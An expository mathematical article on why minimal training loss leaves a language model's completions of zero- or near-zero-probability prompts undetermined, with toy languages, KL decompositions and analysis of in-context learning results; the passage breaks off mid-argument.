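# Functional non-identifiability of autoregressive models: what training loss leaves open about zero-probability prompts

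## What does a language model's training loss measure?

An autoregressive language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It generates text by drawing one piece from those probabilities, adding it to the end and repeating the process. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, classify most publicly released large language models as autoregressive. GPT, Claude and Llama are examples. Developers train such a model by adjusting it on a large body of text until a single number, the training loss, is low. Functional non-identifiability means that two models can both reach the lowest possible loss and still continue certain texts differently.

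### From tokens to whole texts

The pieces are called tokens, and each may be a word, part of a word or a single letter. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models* that even a text with new words contains no new tokens, because any word breaks down into tokens that the model already has. The tokens before the one being predicted form the prefix. A prefix that a user or tester supplies is a prompt, and the tokens that the model generates after it are the completion.

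Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate one step of generation with the prefix "So long and thanks for". Their model gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the model samples "all", it adds the word to the prefix and computes a new set of probabilities. Each set is a conditional distribution, written p(y | x), which gives the probability that token y comes next after the prefix x. Formally, an autoregressive model is just a list of these distributions, one for every possible prefix, including prefixes nobody has ever written. In practice, a single neural network computes all of them with the same parameters.

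Multiplying the conditionals along a text gives the probability of the text as a whole. This is the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · p(end | x₁ … xₙ)

The last factor is the probability of a special end-of-sequence token, which marks where the text stops. Jurafsky and Martin explain that without this token, the probabilities of all texts of any given length would sum to one, so the model would define a separate distribution for each length. They work through an example with a model that looks back only one word, built from 9,332 questions put to a restaurant-guide system in Berkeley. The model gives the query "i want english food" a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, where 0.68 is the probability of stopping after "food". The probabilities of whole texts, calculated this way, make up the joint distribution.

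A model's conditional probabilities can multiply out to a distribution in which the probabilities of all finite texts sum to less than one. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give the example of a model with two letters. While it is writing a's, it adds another a with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise switches to b, after which it can never stop. Finite texts have a total probability of one third, and the rest goes to infinite texts. Du and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen with Transformers, the most widely used type of network for language, so we ignore this case in what follows.

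The route from conditionals to joint distribution also runs backwards. The prefix probability of x, written π(x), is the total probability of all texts that begin with x. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, recover the conditionals as ratios of prefix probabilities:

p(y | x) = π(xy) / π(x), wherever π(x) is above zero

Suppose a machine prints only two messages, "thank you" with probability 3/4 and "thanks" with probability 1/4, and each word is a token. These two messages are the support of the machine's distribution, the set of texts with probability above zero. The prefixes "thank" and "thank you" each have prefix probability 3/4, because only the first message begins with them. Their ratio is 1, so the word after "thank" is always "you". The prefix "thanks you" has prefix probability 0, because neither message begins with it.

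Predicting the next token correctly is thus statistically equivalent to giving whole texts their correct probabilities, but it can take much more computation. Cao and Vempala mention documents that begin with "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can write the document in any order can easily choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number. No practical model is likely to manage this for large enough numbers, so a real network may never reach the lowest possible loss. What that loss would guarantee if a network did reach it is a separate, purely mathematical question.

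### How training scores a prediction

At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, two bits if 1/4, and zero if 1. The training program averages the loss over all positions and changes the network's parameters in small steps that lower the average.

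Jurafsky and Martin describe a practice called teacher forcing, in which the training program replaces each token the model predicts with the correct one before the model predicts the next one. Every prefix that enters the loss is therefore a prefix of some training text. They also explain that predicting raw text is pretraining, the first of three training stages. The second stage, instruction tuning, applies the same loss to a collection of instructions and responses. The third rewards the model for completions that people prefer.

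The token losses along a text add up to the negative logarithm of the text's joint probability, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. A model therefore has a low loss when it gives high probability to the texts in its training data. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable, and Cotterell and colleagues show that minimizing the loss gives the same parameters.

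### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Suppose now that the texts come from a source with joint distribution p, and that q is the model's joint distribution. The average loss of the model per text, over everything that the source might produce, is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

The sum runs over all texts x. If the model matches the source exactly, q equals p and the expression becomes the entropy of the source, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). Entropy measures how unpredictable the source is in itself. The remaining ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, write as

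KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

with the convention that a text of probability zero under p contributes zero to the sum. It is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the log ratio of the two probabilities. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into a difference gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

So the average loss on texts from the source is the source's entropy plus a KL divergence. Training cannot lower the average loss below the entropy, because only the KL divergence depends on the model and it is never negative.

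The machine with two messages shows the arithmetic. Its entropy is −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4), or about 0.811 bits. A model that considers the two messages equally likely has a cross-entropy of exactly one bit, because it gives probability 1/2 to whichever message appears. The difference, 0.189 bits, is the KL divergence. Here are four possible models of the machine:

| Probability of "thank you" | Probability of "thanks" | Probability of all other texts | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
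|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.966 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The last model has infinite loss, although it is right three times in four, because it gives zero probability to a message that does occur, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The third model makes a milder error by giving a tenth of its probability to texts that the machine never prints. This raises its loss only because it leaves less probability for the two real messages; the sum has no term for the texts that are never printed. Neural language models resemble the third model because their usual last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Cotterell and colleagues observe that such models give some probability even to gibberish.

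The order of p and q matters. For the second model, KL(p||q) is 0.189 bits but KL(q||p) is 0.208 bits, because KL(q||p) averages over texts the model generates instead of texts from the machine. Training uses KL(p||q), since the training data come from p.

Developers usually report the loss per token, which makes differences between models look small. Cao and Vempala show that, for documents of exactly n tokens, two models' KL divergences differ by n times the difference in their per-token losses. For 2,000-token documents, a loss difference of 0.001 bits per token is a difference of two bits in KL divergence.

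KL divergence is zero only if p and q are the same joint distribution, so a model with the lowest possible average loss gives every complete text exactly the probability that the source gives it.

### Fresh text from the same source

Developers have only a finite sample from the source, and a low loss on that sample may be weak evidence that a model fits the source. Jurafsky and Martin built a model on the works of Shakespeare, about 885,000 words, that predicts each word from the three before it. After "It cannot be", the model has only six possible continuations, and one of the sentences it produced, "It cannot be but so", is a line from *King John*. Such a model fits its training text closely because it has stored much of that text.

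For this reason, developers hold back part of the data as a test set and measure the loss there. The test loss estimates the cross-entropy above, and with enough fresh texts the two agree. In another experiment, Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. The model that ignored context had a loss of about 9.9 bits per word. The loss was about 7.4 bits for the model that used the previous word and 6.8 bits for the model that used the previous two.

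A model generalises, in the statistical sense, if it performs as well on fresh data from the training distribution as on the training data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use the term this way in *Position*, and call generalisation perfect when KL(p||q) is zero. Cao and Vempala consider tests for distinguishing the model's continuation of a prefix from the real one, using a short stretch of the text that follows the prefix. As the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, the average success of every such test shrinks too, but this average is over prefixes drawn from the training distribution.

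That guarantee does not cover text from other sources. Jurafsky and Martin compared sentences generated by their Shakespeare model with sentences generated by a *Wall Street Journal* model and found almost no phrases in common, although both models were trained on English. They conclude that a statistical model is of little use for predicting text that differs this much from its training text. A low test loss on one newspaper is evidence that the model predicts that newspaper well, but a claim about other text needs a separate argument.

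Much theoretical work on deep learning has been about why large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly also do well on the test set. Reizinger and colleagues suppose that a model has also reached the minimum test loss, and ask what else is true of it.

### Identifiability

The concept of identifiability, applied here to training loss, comes from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal its value. Suppose a warehouse weighs sealed parcels, each made up of a standard box and standard contents. Every reading is the weight of the box plus the weight of the contents, with a little random error. If the readings average five kilograms, the box may weigh one kilogram and the contents four, or the box two and the contents three. A million more readings would determine the sum to the gram but not how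 it divides between box and contents, so only the sum is identifiable.

More data of the same kind would reduce ordinary uncertainty, but it would not reduce this. The uncertainty does no harm as long as the warehouse only handles sealed parcels, because every division of the five kilograms between box and contents predicts the same readings. But if somebody weighs an empty box, two divisions that predicted the same reading for every sealed parcel can predict different readings, such as one kilogram and two kilograms.

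Reizinger and colleagues write that identifiability in machine learning amounts to a guarantee that only one model attains the minimum test loss. Standard theorems assume this. Cotterell and colleagues, for example, include a unique minimum among the premises when they state that maximum likelihood finds the true parameters as the data grow. What counts as "one model" depends on the purpose. Two networks with different parameters may compute the same probabilities after every prefix, and a user who only reads their completions could never tell them apart. For a language model's behaviour to be identifiable, only its list of conditionals has to be unique.

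The lowest possible test loss determines a model's joint distribution over complete texts. But users rely on the model's conditional distributions, and they can type any prefix. Does the lowest possible test loss also determine the model's behaviour on every prompt?

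## Why does a perfect fit leave some completions undetermined?

The lowest possible test loss does not determine a model's behaviour on every prompt. If no text from the source begins with a certain prompt, that prompt never appears in training or testing, so the model's predictions after it do not affect the loss. Functional non-identifiability means that different sets of conditional distributions produce the same joint distribution. According to Reizinger and colleagues, only a source that gives every finite prefix a probability above zero is guaranteed to be free of it.

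With p for the source, q for the model and π for the source's prefix probabilities, as before, the claim is

KL(p||q) = 0 exactly when q(· | x) = p(· | x) for every prefix x with π(x) > 0

The dot stands for all possible next tokens, including the end-of-sequence token. The condition does not cover prefixes with π(x) = 0, so a perfect model can have any next-token distribution after them.

### Splitting the divergence by prefix

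The proof rewrites the KL divergence as a sum over prefixes. For a single text, the chain rule turns p(x) / q(x) into a product of ratios, one for each prediction, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log [ p(x₁ … xₙ) / q(x₁ … xₙ) ] = Σ log [ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over all n tokens and the end-of-sequence token that follows them. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over texts from the source.

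Now collect all the terms that belong to the same prefix x. A text from the source begins with x with probability π(x), and when it does, the next token is y with probability p(y | x). The prefix therefore contributes π(x) · Σ p(y | x) log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] to the average. Apart from the factor π(x), this is itself a KL divergence, between two distributions over the next token. Adding up the contributions gives

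KL(p||q) = Σ π(x) · KL( p(· | x) || q(· | x) )

where the sum runs over the prefixes with π(x) > 0. No other prefix occurs in any text that the average covers.

No term in this sum can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. Since the weights π(x) are positive, q must then have the same next-token distribution as p at every prefix in the sum. Conversely, if q and p agree at all of these prefixes, the total is zero.

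We can check this with the machine from the previous section, which prints "thank you" three times in four and "thanks" otherwise. A model that assigns the two messages equal probability is wrong only at the empty prefix, where it gives "thank" a probability of 1/2 instead of 3/4. The empty prefix has weight 1 and contributes 0.189 bits, which is the whole KL divergence.

Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, prove the formula for texts of any length. They assume that the cross-entropy is finite, because otherwise the proof might have to subtract infinity from infinity. They also warn that the weights π(x) are not a probability distribution. A text of n tokens has n + 1 prefixes, counting the empty one and the complete text, so the weights add up to the average number of predictions per text, which may be infinite.

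### A language with two texts

Suppose a source produces only "ab" and "aabb", each with probability 1/2, and every letter is a token. Six prefixes are reachable, meaning that their prefix probability is above zero:

| Prefix | Prefix probability | Next token | Contribution to the lowest loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | a | 0 |
| a | 1 | a or b, each with probability 1/2 | 1 |
| aa | 1/2 | b | 0 |
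| ab | 1/2 | end | 0 |
| aab | 1/2 | b | 0 |
| aabb | 1/2 | end | 0 |

Only the token after the first a is uncertain, so the lowest possible loss is one bit per text, or ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. A model reaches this loss only if it has exactly these six next-token distributions.

The source never produces "aa" as a complete text, but "aa" is a reachable prefix because "aabb" begins with it. The prompt "aba" is unreachable, since neither "ab" nor "aabb" begins with it.

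Consider two models that both have the six distributions in the table. After "aba", the balancing model adds b and stops, which gives "abab", a text with as many a's as b's. The stopping model ends the text at once and leaves "aba". Multiplying the conditionals along these two texts gives

balancing model, "abab": 1 × 1/2 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0

stopping model, "aba": 1 × 1/2 × 0 × 1 = 0

Each model gives probability 1/2 to "ab", 1/2 to "aabb" and 0 to any other text. Both have a loss of one bit and a KL divergence of zero from the source.

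The zero in each product is the probability of a after "ab". Training determines this number, because giving a any probability after "ab" lowers the probability of the end token and raises the loss. But a user who types "aba" has supplied the a, so generation starts from the distribution after "aba" and the factor of zero no longer applies. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes such a prompt as a causal intervention, in which somebody changes the text by hand and the model has to continue from there.

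The balancing and stopping models are two of infinitely many perfect models. There are 31 strings of at most four letters, counting the empty one, and 25 of them are unreachable, as is every longer string. At each unreachable prefix, a perfect model may have any probabilities for a, b and the end token. It may add a's to "aba" forever, since it never produces "aba" when it starts from an empty prompt. More data from this source would not narrow the choice, because a million new texts would be about half a million copies of "ab" and half a million of "aabb".

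### Many lists of conditionals, one joint distribution

The rule for recovering conditionals from prefix probabilities gives no value after "aba", because the probability of b would be π(abab) / π(aba), which is 0/0. Cotterell and colleagues face the same case when they prove that every distribution over texts has a list of conditionals that produces it. They say the conditionals after such a prefix "can be arbitrarily defined", because the text has probability zero whatever their values. The arbitrary choice is harmless for their theorem, which needs only one suitable list to exist, but it matters to someone who gives the model that prompt and reads the completion.

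Mészáros and colleagues reduce the situation to two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, where X₁ is always 1. Two models both assign probability 1 to X₁ = 1 and give the same distribution for X₂ when X₁ is 1. They differ only in the distribution of X₂ when X₁ is 0, where one assigns probability 1 to X₂ = 0 and the other assigns probability 1 to X₂ = 1. The joint probability of two zeros is 0 × 1 under the first model and 0 × 0 under the second, so it is 0 under both, and the remaining joint probabilities also match. Different sets of conditional distributions can therefore produce the same joint distribution.

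Let r be the probability that X₁ is 0, and s the conditional probability that X₂ is 0 given that X₁ is 0. The joint distribution gives the probability that both are 0, which is r · s. If r is above zero, even one in a billion, dividing this product by r recovers s. If r is 0, the product is 0 for every s from 0 to 1, so all these values of s give the same joint distribution.

A joint distribution determines conditional probabilities except on events of probability zero, where two versions of a conditional distribution can disagree and both be correct. According to lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, the average divergence between two sets of conditionals can be finite even if the divergence is infinite under some conditions, provided that those conditions have total probability zero. In the toy language, after "aba", the balancing model assigns probability 1 to b and the stopping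 model assigns probability 1 to the end token. The KL divergence between their predictions is therefore infinite, but it has zero weight in the average.

Reizinger and colleagues say that the mathematics is well known and that their point is its consequences for language models. Malagutti and colleagues believe that their formula for whole texts is new, but it is closely related to a textbook result. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define conditional divergence for two variables as a sum in which each value x has weight P(x). The chain rule for KL divergence adds this sum to the divergence between the distributions of the first variable. Applying the rule one token at a time gives the prefix formula for texts of a fixed length.

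One can define the missing conditional after "aba" by spreading a tiny probability over the impossible texts and letting it shrink to zero, but the result depends on how one spreads it. Builders of n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it by counting, faced a similar problem with histories that were not in the training text. Malagutti and colleagues review several of their remedies, known as smoothing. Add-λ smoothing adds a small constant λ to the count of every possible next token. Since "aba" has a count of zero, each of the three possible tokens then has probability λ/(3λ) = 1/3, and this remains true as λ goes to zero. Another method drops letters from the front of "aba" until the data contain what is left, which is the history "a". In the toy language, b follows a two times in three and another a follows one time in three, so this method predicts b with probability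 2/3 and never predicts the end token, even though it uses the same data as add-λ smoothing.

If the source is a grammar or a machine with two messages, no completion of "aba" can be a mistake. The source may also be an autoregressive model, as in an example from Mészáros and colleagues. Bob generates texts with a language model. Charlie gives the model a prompt that it would never produce, and Alice, who has seen only the generated texts, has to predict the completion. In this case there is a right answer, because Bob's model has a definite next-token distribution after every prefix. But the balancing model and the stopping model both generate "ab" and "aabb" in equal proportion, so if Bob has one of them, Alice can't determine which from any number of texts. Her prediction has to rest on assumptions about which models are more plausible to begin with.

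### Networks that never give probability zero

The two models above use exact zeros, which a softmax never produces. One could therefore object that a softmax network gives every text, and hence every prefix, positive probability, so the division is always defined and the network's joint distribution determines all of its conditionals. Reizinger and colleagues invite this objection when they write that autoregressive models are non-identifiable "unless their support spans the entire space of sequences", since a softmax network's support does span that space.

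The loss weights each prefix by its probability under the source, so every prefix has positive weight only if the source has full support. The network's softmax gives every prefix positive probability under the network's own joint distribution, but it cannot change what the source produces.

A small leak in the toy models makes this concrete. Suppose that both models, after "ab", give a probability of 0.01 to another a and 0.99 to the end token. Each now gives 0.495 to "ab" and 0.5 to "aabb". The remaining 0.005 goes to "abab" in the balancing model and to "aba" in the stopping model. The joint distributions are no longer the same, and somebody who sampled a few thousand texts from each model would notice, because about one text in 200 would be "abab" from one and "aba" from the other. The KL divergence from the source, however, is

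1/2 · log₂ (0.5 / 0.495) + 1/2 · log₂ (0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.00725 bits

for both. The only texts in the calculation are "ab" and "aabb", so the completion of "aba" does not enter it. A real softmax would leak a little probability at every other prefix too. This would raise both losses by the same amount, as long as the two models still agreed at the six reachable prefixes.

If the models give "aba" a prefix probability of exactly zero, they have the same joint distribution, so no divergence or statistical test on their unprompted texts can distinguish them. If they give it a positive probability, comparing the models directly can reveal the difference, but their KL divergence from the source cannot.

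Replacing KL divergence with another standard measure of distance from the source does not separate the two models. The total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, both compare distributions text by text. For texts that the source never produces, each adds a fixed multiple of the total probability that the model gives them, so the result depends on the 0.005 given to such texts but not on whether it went to "abab" or "aba". The reversed divergence KL(q||p) is infinite for both models, since both can generate texts that the source never does. A measure that compares completions directly would separate the models if the prompts included "aba". Amini and colleagues describe this practice for dialogue and summarization, where researchers average the divergence over a chosen collection of prompts.

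If some texts are impossible under the source, a softmax network can approach the lowest loss but never reach it, because it always gives those texts a little probability. Reducing the probability of impossible continuations after "ab" from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the KL divergence to about 0.00007 bits, and the balancing model can still add b after "aba" with the same probability as before. The result for softmax networks is therefore that models of both kinds can get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss. Strictly, this result is about lists of conditionals, and a particular network design may be unable to represent every list or may favour some over others.

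The exact zeros can also return after training, because developers often do not sample from the full distribution. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a set total such as 95 per cent, and discards the rest. After "ab" the end token alone has 99 per cent, so the program never picks "a". Both leaky models then generate only "ab" and "aabb", in equal proportion. A tester who read only their unprompted texts would again find no difference between the models, although prompting them with "aba" would still reveal one immediately.

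### Which properties remain open

Reizinger and colleagues conclude that any property a model either has or lacks is non-identifiable if it depends only on the model's completions of zero-probability prompts. Their main example is rule extrapolation in the language aⁿbⁿ, where each text is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's; the two shortest are "ab" and "aabb". A model shows rule extrapolation if it still makes the numbers of a's and b's equal when the prompt, like "aba", has already broken the rule about order.

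The proof constructs two models that both use the source's own conditionals at every reachable prefix. At the unreachable prefixes, one model uses conditionals that have the property, and the other uses conditionals that lack it. Both models have a KL divergence of zero from the source. The construction requires only that conditionals of both sorts exist.

In their appendix, Reizinger and colleagues define a property as a function of a probability distribution over texts. That definition is too narrow, because the original balancing and stopping models have the same distribution over texts but differ in rule extrapolation. For zero-probability prompts, the property has to be a function of the list of conditionals.

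Many properties of interest concern both reachable and unreachable prompts. For example, a model might complete every prompt so that the whole text has equal numbers of a's and b's. If the source produced unbalanced texts, every perfect model would produce them too, so none would have this property. The toy source produces only balanced texts, so every perfect model balances the reachable prompts, but the balancing model also balances the unreachable prompt "aba" and the stopping model does not. A perfect fit can therefore be enough to refute a claim about all prompts, but it cannot establish the claim if some unreachable prompt could violate it.

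Completions of such prompts need not be random, and training can still influence them. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* describes behaviour on out-of-distribution prompts as "only weakly constrained by pretraining". This wording is milder than the theorem's, which is reasonable because pretraining involves a network and an optimization procedure as well as a loss.

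Functional non-identifiability differs from parameter non-identifiability, in which different parameters produce the same list of conditionals. For example, adding the same number to all the scores that go into a softmax leaves every probability unchanged. Two networks with the same conditionals may still diverge when developers train them further. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023), who embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its predictions. Ordinary training of the larger network led to a different solution with the same pretraining loss, and after further training on new tasks, the two solutions' accuracies differed by 10 per cent. With functional non-identifiability, the networks already disagree on some prompt before any further training.

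## What changes when a prompt is very unlikely rather than impossible?

If the source gives every prefix a probability above zero, only one set of conditionals reaches the lowest possible loss, and strict non-identifiability disappears. But real models only come near that minimum, and a model whose loss is slightly above it can still complete a very unlikely prompt in the opposite way from the source.

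### The price of a wrong completion

When we split the KL divergence by prefix, as in the previous section, no term is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. If KL(p||q) is at most ε, then at every prefix x

KL( p(· | x) || q(· | x) ) ≤ ε / π(x)

The limit is 2ε for a prefix that begins half of all texts, but a trillion times ε for a prompt that begins one text in a trillion, which is too large to constrain the model in practice. The bound cannot be tightened, because a model may differ from the source only at x, and then the two sides of the bound are equal.

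Suppose that after some prompt the source continues with "yes" 99 times in 100 and with "no" once. A model reverses these two probabilities and copies the source everywhere else. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the divergence at this prompt is

0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 0.98 ln 99 ≈ 4.5

If the prompt has probability 10⁻¹², the reversal adds 4.5 × 10⁻¹² nats per text to the loss. A test set of a billion texts has about one chance in a thousand of containing the prompt. If it doesn't, the model and the source have exactly the same test loss.

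A KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats per text rules out such a reversal only at prompts that begin more than about one text in 450. If the prompts are rare enough, a model can reverse many preferences and stay within this bound. A million reversals, each at a prompt of probability 10⁻¹², add a total of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the divergence.

### Divergences between real models

As Amini and colleagues explain, the KL divergence between two large language models is a sum over infinitely many texts. Researchers can't compute it exactly, so they estimate it from a sample. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public training corpus, averaging 972 bytes each. It used the method from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025), which takes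 the difference between the log-probabilities that two models assign to each text and approximates the KL divergence as half the variance of this difference across texts.

The medians below are from Kishino and colleagues, converted to nats per text of average length. The checkpoints are copies of Pythia models saved during training, and quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits.

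| Models compared | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) | Nats per text |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 7.4 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 270 |
| A model before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 | 297 |
| Two models chosen at random | 2.2 | 1,480 |

Even the smallest of these is more than a trillion times the KL divergence that the reversal would cause. By this measure, a thousand steps near the end of training, when the model hardly seems to change, change it much more than the reversal would. The reversal also would not show up in the estimates unless one of the 10,000 texts happened to contain the prompt.

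These figures compare models with one another. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that one cannot in general estimate a model's divergence from the source, because it depends on the unknown probabilities that the source gives to texts. Kishino and colleagues take the lowest loss among their models, about 0.71 bits per byte, as a rough upper estimate of the source's entropy. It is unknown how much of that loss is error rather than entropy, but even an error of a millionth of a bit per byte would allow an enormous number of reversals at rare prompts.

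### A definition of near-equivalence

Reizinger and colleagues introduced the term ε-non-identifiability for this situation. Their definition of a property as a function of the joint distribution, too narrow for impossible prompts, works here because, with full support, the joint distribution determines every conditional. Write A(p) = 1 if p has property A and A(p) = 0 if it lacks it. In their appendix, A is ε-non-identifiable if there are two distributions p and q such that

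A(p) = 1, A(q) = 0 and KL(p||q) ≤ ε

This condition is easy to satisfy. For example, suppose the property is giving the text "ab" a probability of at least 1/2. A distribution that gives it exactly 1/2 has the property, but an arbitrarily close distribution that gives it slightly less does not, so the property is ε-non-identifiable for every positive ε. The informal definition in the main text is more demanding because it requires that, for a particular p, some q close to it lacks the property.

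Even then, the size of the change in behaviour matters. Reversing a preference of 51 to 49 at a prompt that begins every text raises the loss by only 0.0008 nats, and few users would notice. Rare prompts matter because a large change there can raise the loss just as little. Reizinger and colleagues apply their definition to in-context learning, an ability that many people rely on.

### Learning a task from the prompt

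In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of prompting GPT-3 with "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". The model's most probable next word is "Polish".

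Such a prompt is odd because it jumps from a nationality to another person's name, whereas biographies usually go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To explain why a model trained on ordinary documents can still use the examples, Xie and colleagues assume that the source writes each document in two steps. It first draws a concept θ, such as the usual order of facts in a biography, from a prior distribution. It then generates the tokens with a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. The next state depends only on the current one, with probabilities set by θ.

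A prompt in this model consists of n examples and a test input. Each example has k tokens, ending with the answer, and is followed by a delimiter such as a line break. All the examples come from the same concept, θ*. By Bayes' rule, after n examples the weight of any other concept θ relative to θ* is its relative prior weight times exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at −0.5, 20 examples multiply the weight of θ by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The awkward jumps between examples can distort this inference, so Xie and colleagues require each example to provide more evidence for θ* than the jumps can provide against it. Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, they prove that the source's most probable next token becomes the right answer as n grows.

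The theorem is about the source, so it also holds for a model that fits the source exactly. According to *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023), most theoretical work on in-context learning did not analyze pretraining, and several papers assumed an arbitrarily precise model. Reizinger and colleagues ask what happens when the fit is very good but not exact.

### The proof for long prompts

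Their Proposition 3.1 states that, for every ε > 0 and every sufficiently large n, there is a model qₙ with KL(p||qₙ) ≤ ε whose most probable answer after a prompt with n examples is wrong. They construct qₙ by copying the source and changing only its answers to these prompts.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of the source's two most likely answers after such a prompt, with the right answer first. The model qₙ gives

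right answer: (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2

runner-up: (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2

where δ is a small positive number. The two probabilities have the same sum as before, but the runner-up is now slightly ahead. With a₁ = 0.90, a₂ = 0.06 and δ = 0.001, they become 0.4795 and 0.4805.

Exchanging a₁ and a₂ would also work, but it could raise the loss a lot if a₂ is tiny, because the log ratio of the two has no upper limit. Moving both close to their average leaves the right answer with at least nearly half its former probability, so the log ratio of p to qₙ is at most log(2/(1−δ)), or little more than log 2. A user who always takes the most probable answer will now always get a wrong answer. A user who samples from the model in the example will still get the right answer 48 per cent of the time, so the failure in the proposition is less severe than the reversal from 99 to 1.

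δ has to be small for this bound to hold; one divided by the number of tokens in the vocabulary is small enough. The formula for δ in the paper also permits a₁ + a₂, which would give the right answer a probability of zero and make the KL divergence infinite. This is a slip in the choice of a constant and does not affect the idea.

Since qₙ differs from the source only in its answers to prompts with n examples, the KL divergence satisfies

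KL(p||qₙ) ≤ log(2/(1−δ)) · P(prompt-shaped text with n examples)

The last factor is the probability that a document from the source has delimiters everywhere a prompt has them. Only certain hidden states, called delimiter states, emit delimiters. Xie and colleagues assume that, for every concept except θ*, the probability of moving from any state to a given delimiter state is below a constant c₂. Reizinger and colleagues take c₂ to be less than 1 and conclude that n delimiters in fixed places have a probability of at most c₂ⁿ. The divergence is then at most log(2/(1−δ)) · c₂ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. If c₂ is 0.1, the bound is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ nats with ten examples.

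If there are several delimiter states, this step needs another condition, because c₂ limits each state's probability separately. For example, two states with probability 0.5 each satisfy a limit of 0.6 but make a delimiter certain. The argument works if the total probability of moving to a delimiter state stays below some constant c < 1, which then replaces c₂.

### If the true concept has positive weight

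The bound on delimiters does not cover θ*, the concept behind the prompt. Reizinger and colleagues drop θ* from the calculation because a single point has measure zero. That is correct if the prior over concepts is continuous, but not if it gives θ* a positive weight w. In the synthetic data of Xie and colleagues, for example, each of five concepts has a weight of 1/5.

The bound then has an additional term, w times the probability of a prompt-shaped text under θ*. In principle this term could stay large. If every document written under θ* were a list of examples, prompts would make up at least a fraction w of the source's output however long they were. Making all their answers wrong would then increase the KL divergence by an amount that did not shrink as n grew, so a model with a sufficiently low KL divergence could not get them all wrong.

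Another of Xie and colleagues' assumptions excludes this case. Under θ*, every transition between hidden states has a probability above some constant c₅ > 0. The source therefore misses the delimiter at each required place with probability at least c₅, and produces all n delimiters with probability at most (1 − c₅)ⁿ. The additional term still goes to zero, so the proposition still holds, though possibly only for much longer prompts. With c₅ = 0.01, the upper bound on the probability of a prompt-shaped text is still about 0.37 at 100 examples.

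The conclusion changes when the training data consist of prompts. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the model trains on the same kind of example sequences that it later receives as prompts. A theorem in the paper bounds the gap between the model's in-context predictions and the best possible ones. One part of the bound depends on how well the network can represent the best predictor, and the other shrinks as the number of training prompts grows. Low training loss is informative about in-context learning in this setting because the loss is measured on such prompts.

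### One model that fails at every long prompt

In Proposition 3.1, the model qₙ depends on n, the number of examples. If we extend qₙ to longer texts using the source's conditional probabilities, it is wrong after exactly n examples but right again after n + 1. Xie and colleagues define in-context learning by what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, so by their definition qₙ can still learn in context. The proposition as stated therefore does not quite show that in-context learning is ε-non-identifiable.

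A single model can fail at all long prompts, however. Let q change the answers, in the same way as before, after every prompt with m or more examples. These changes are at different prefixes, so their costs add up:

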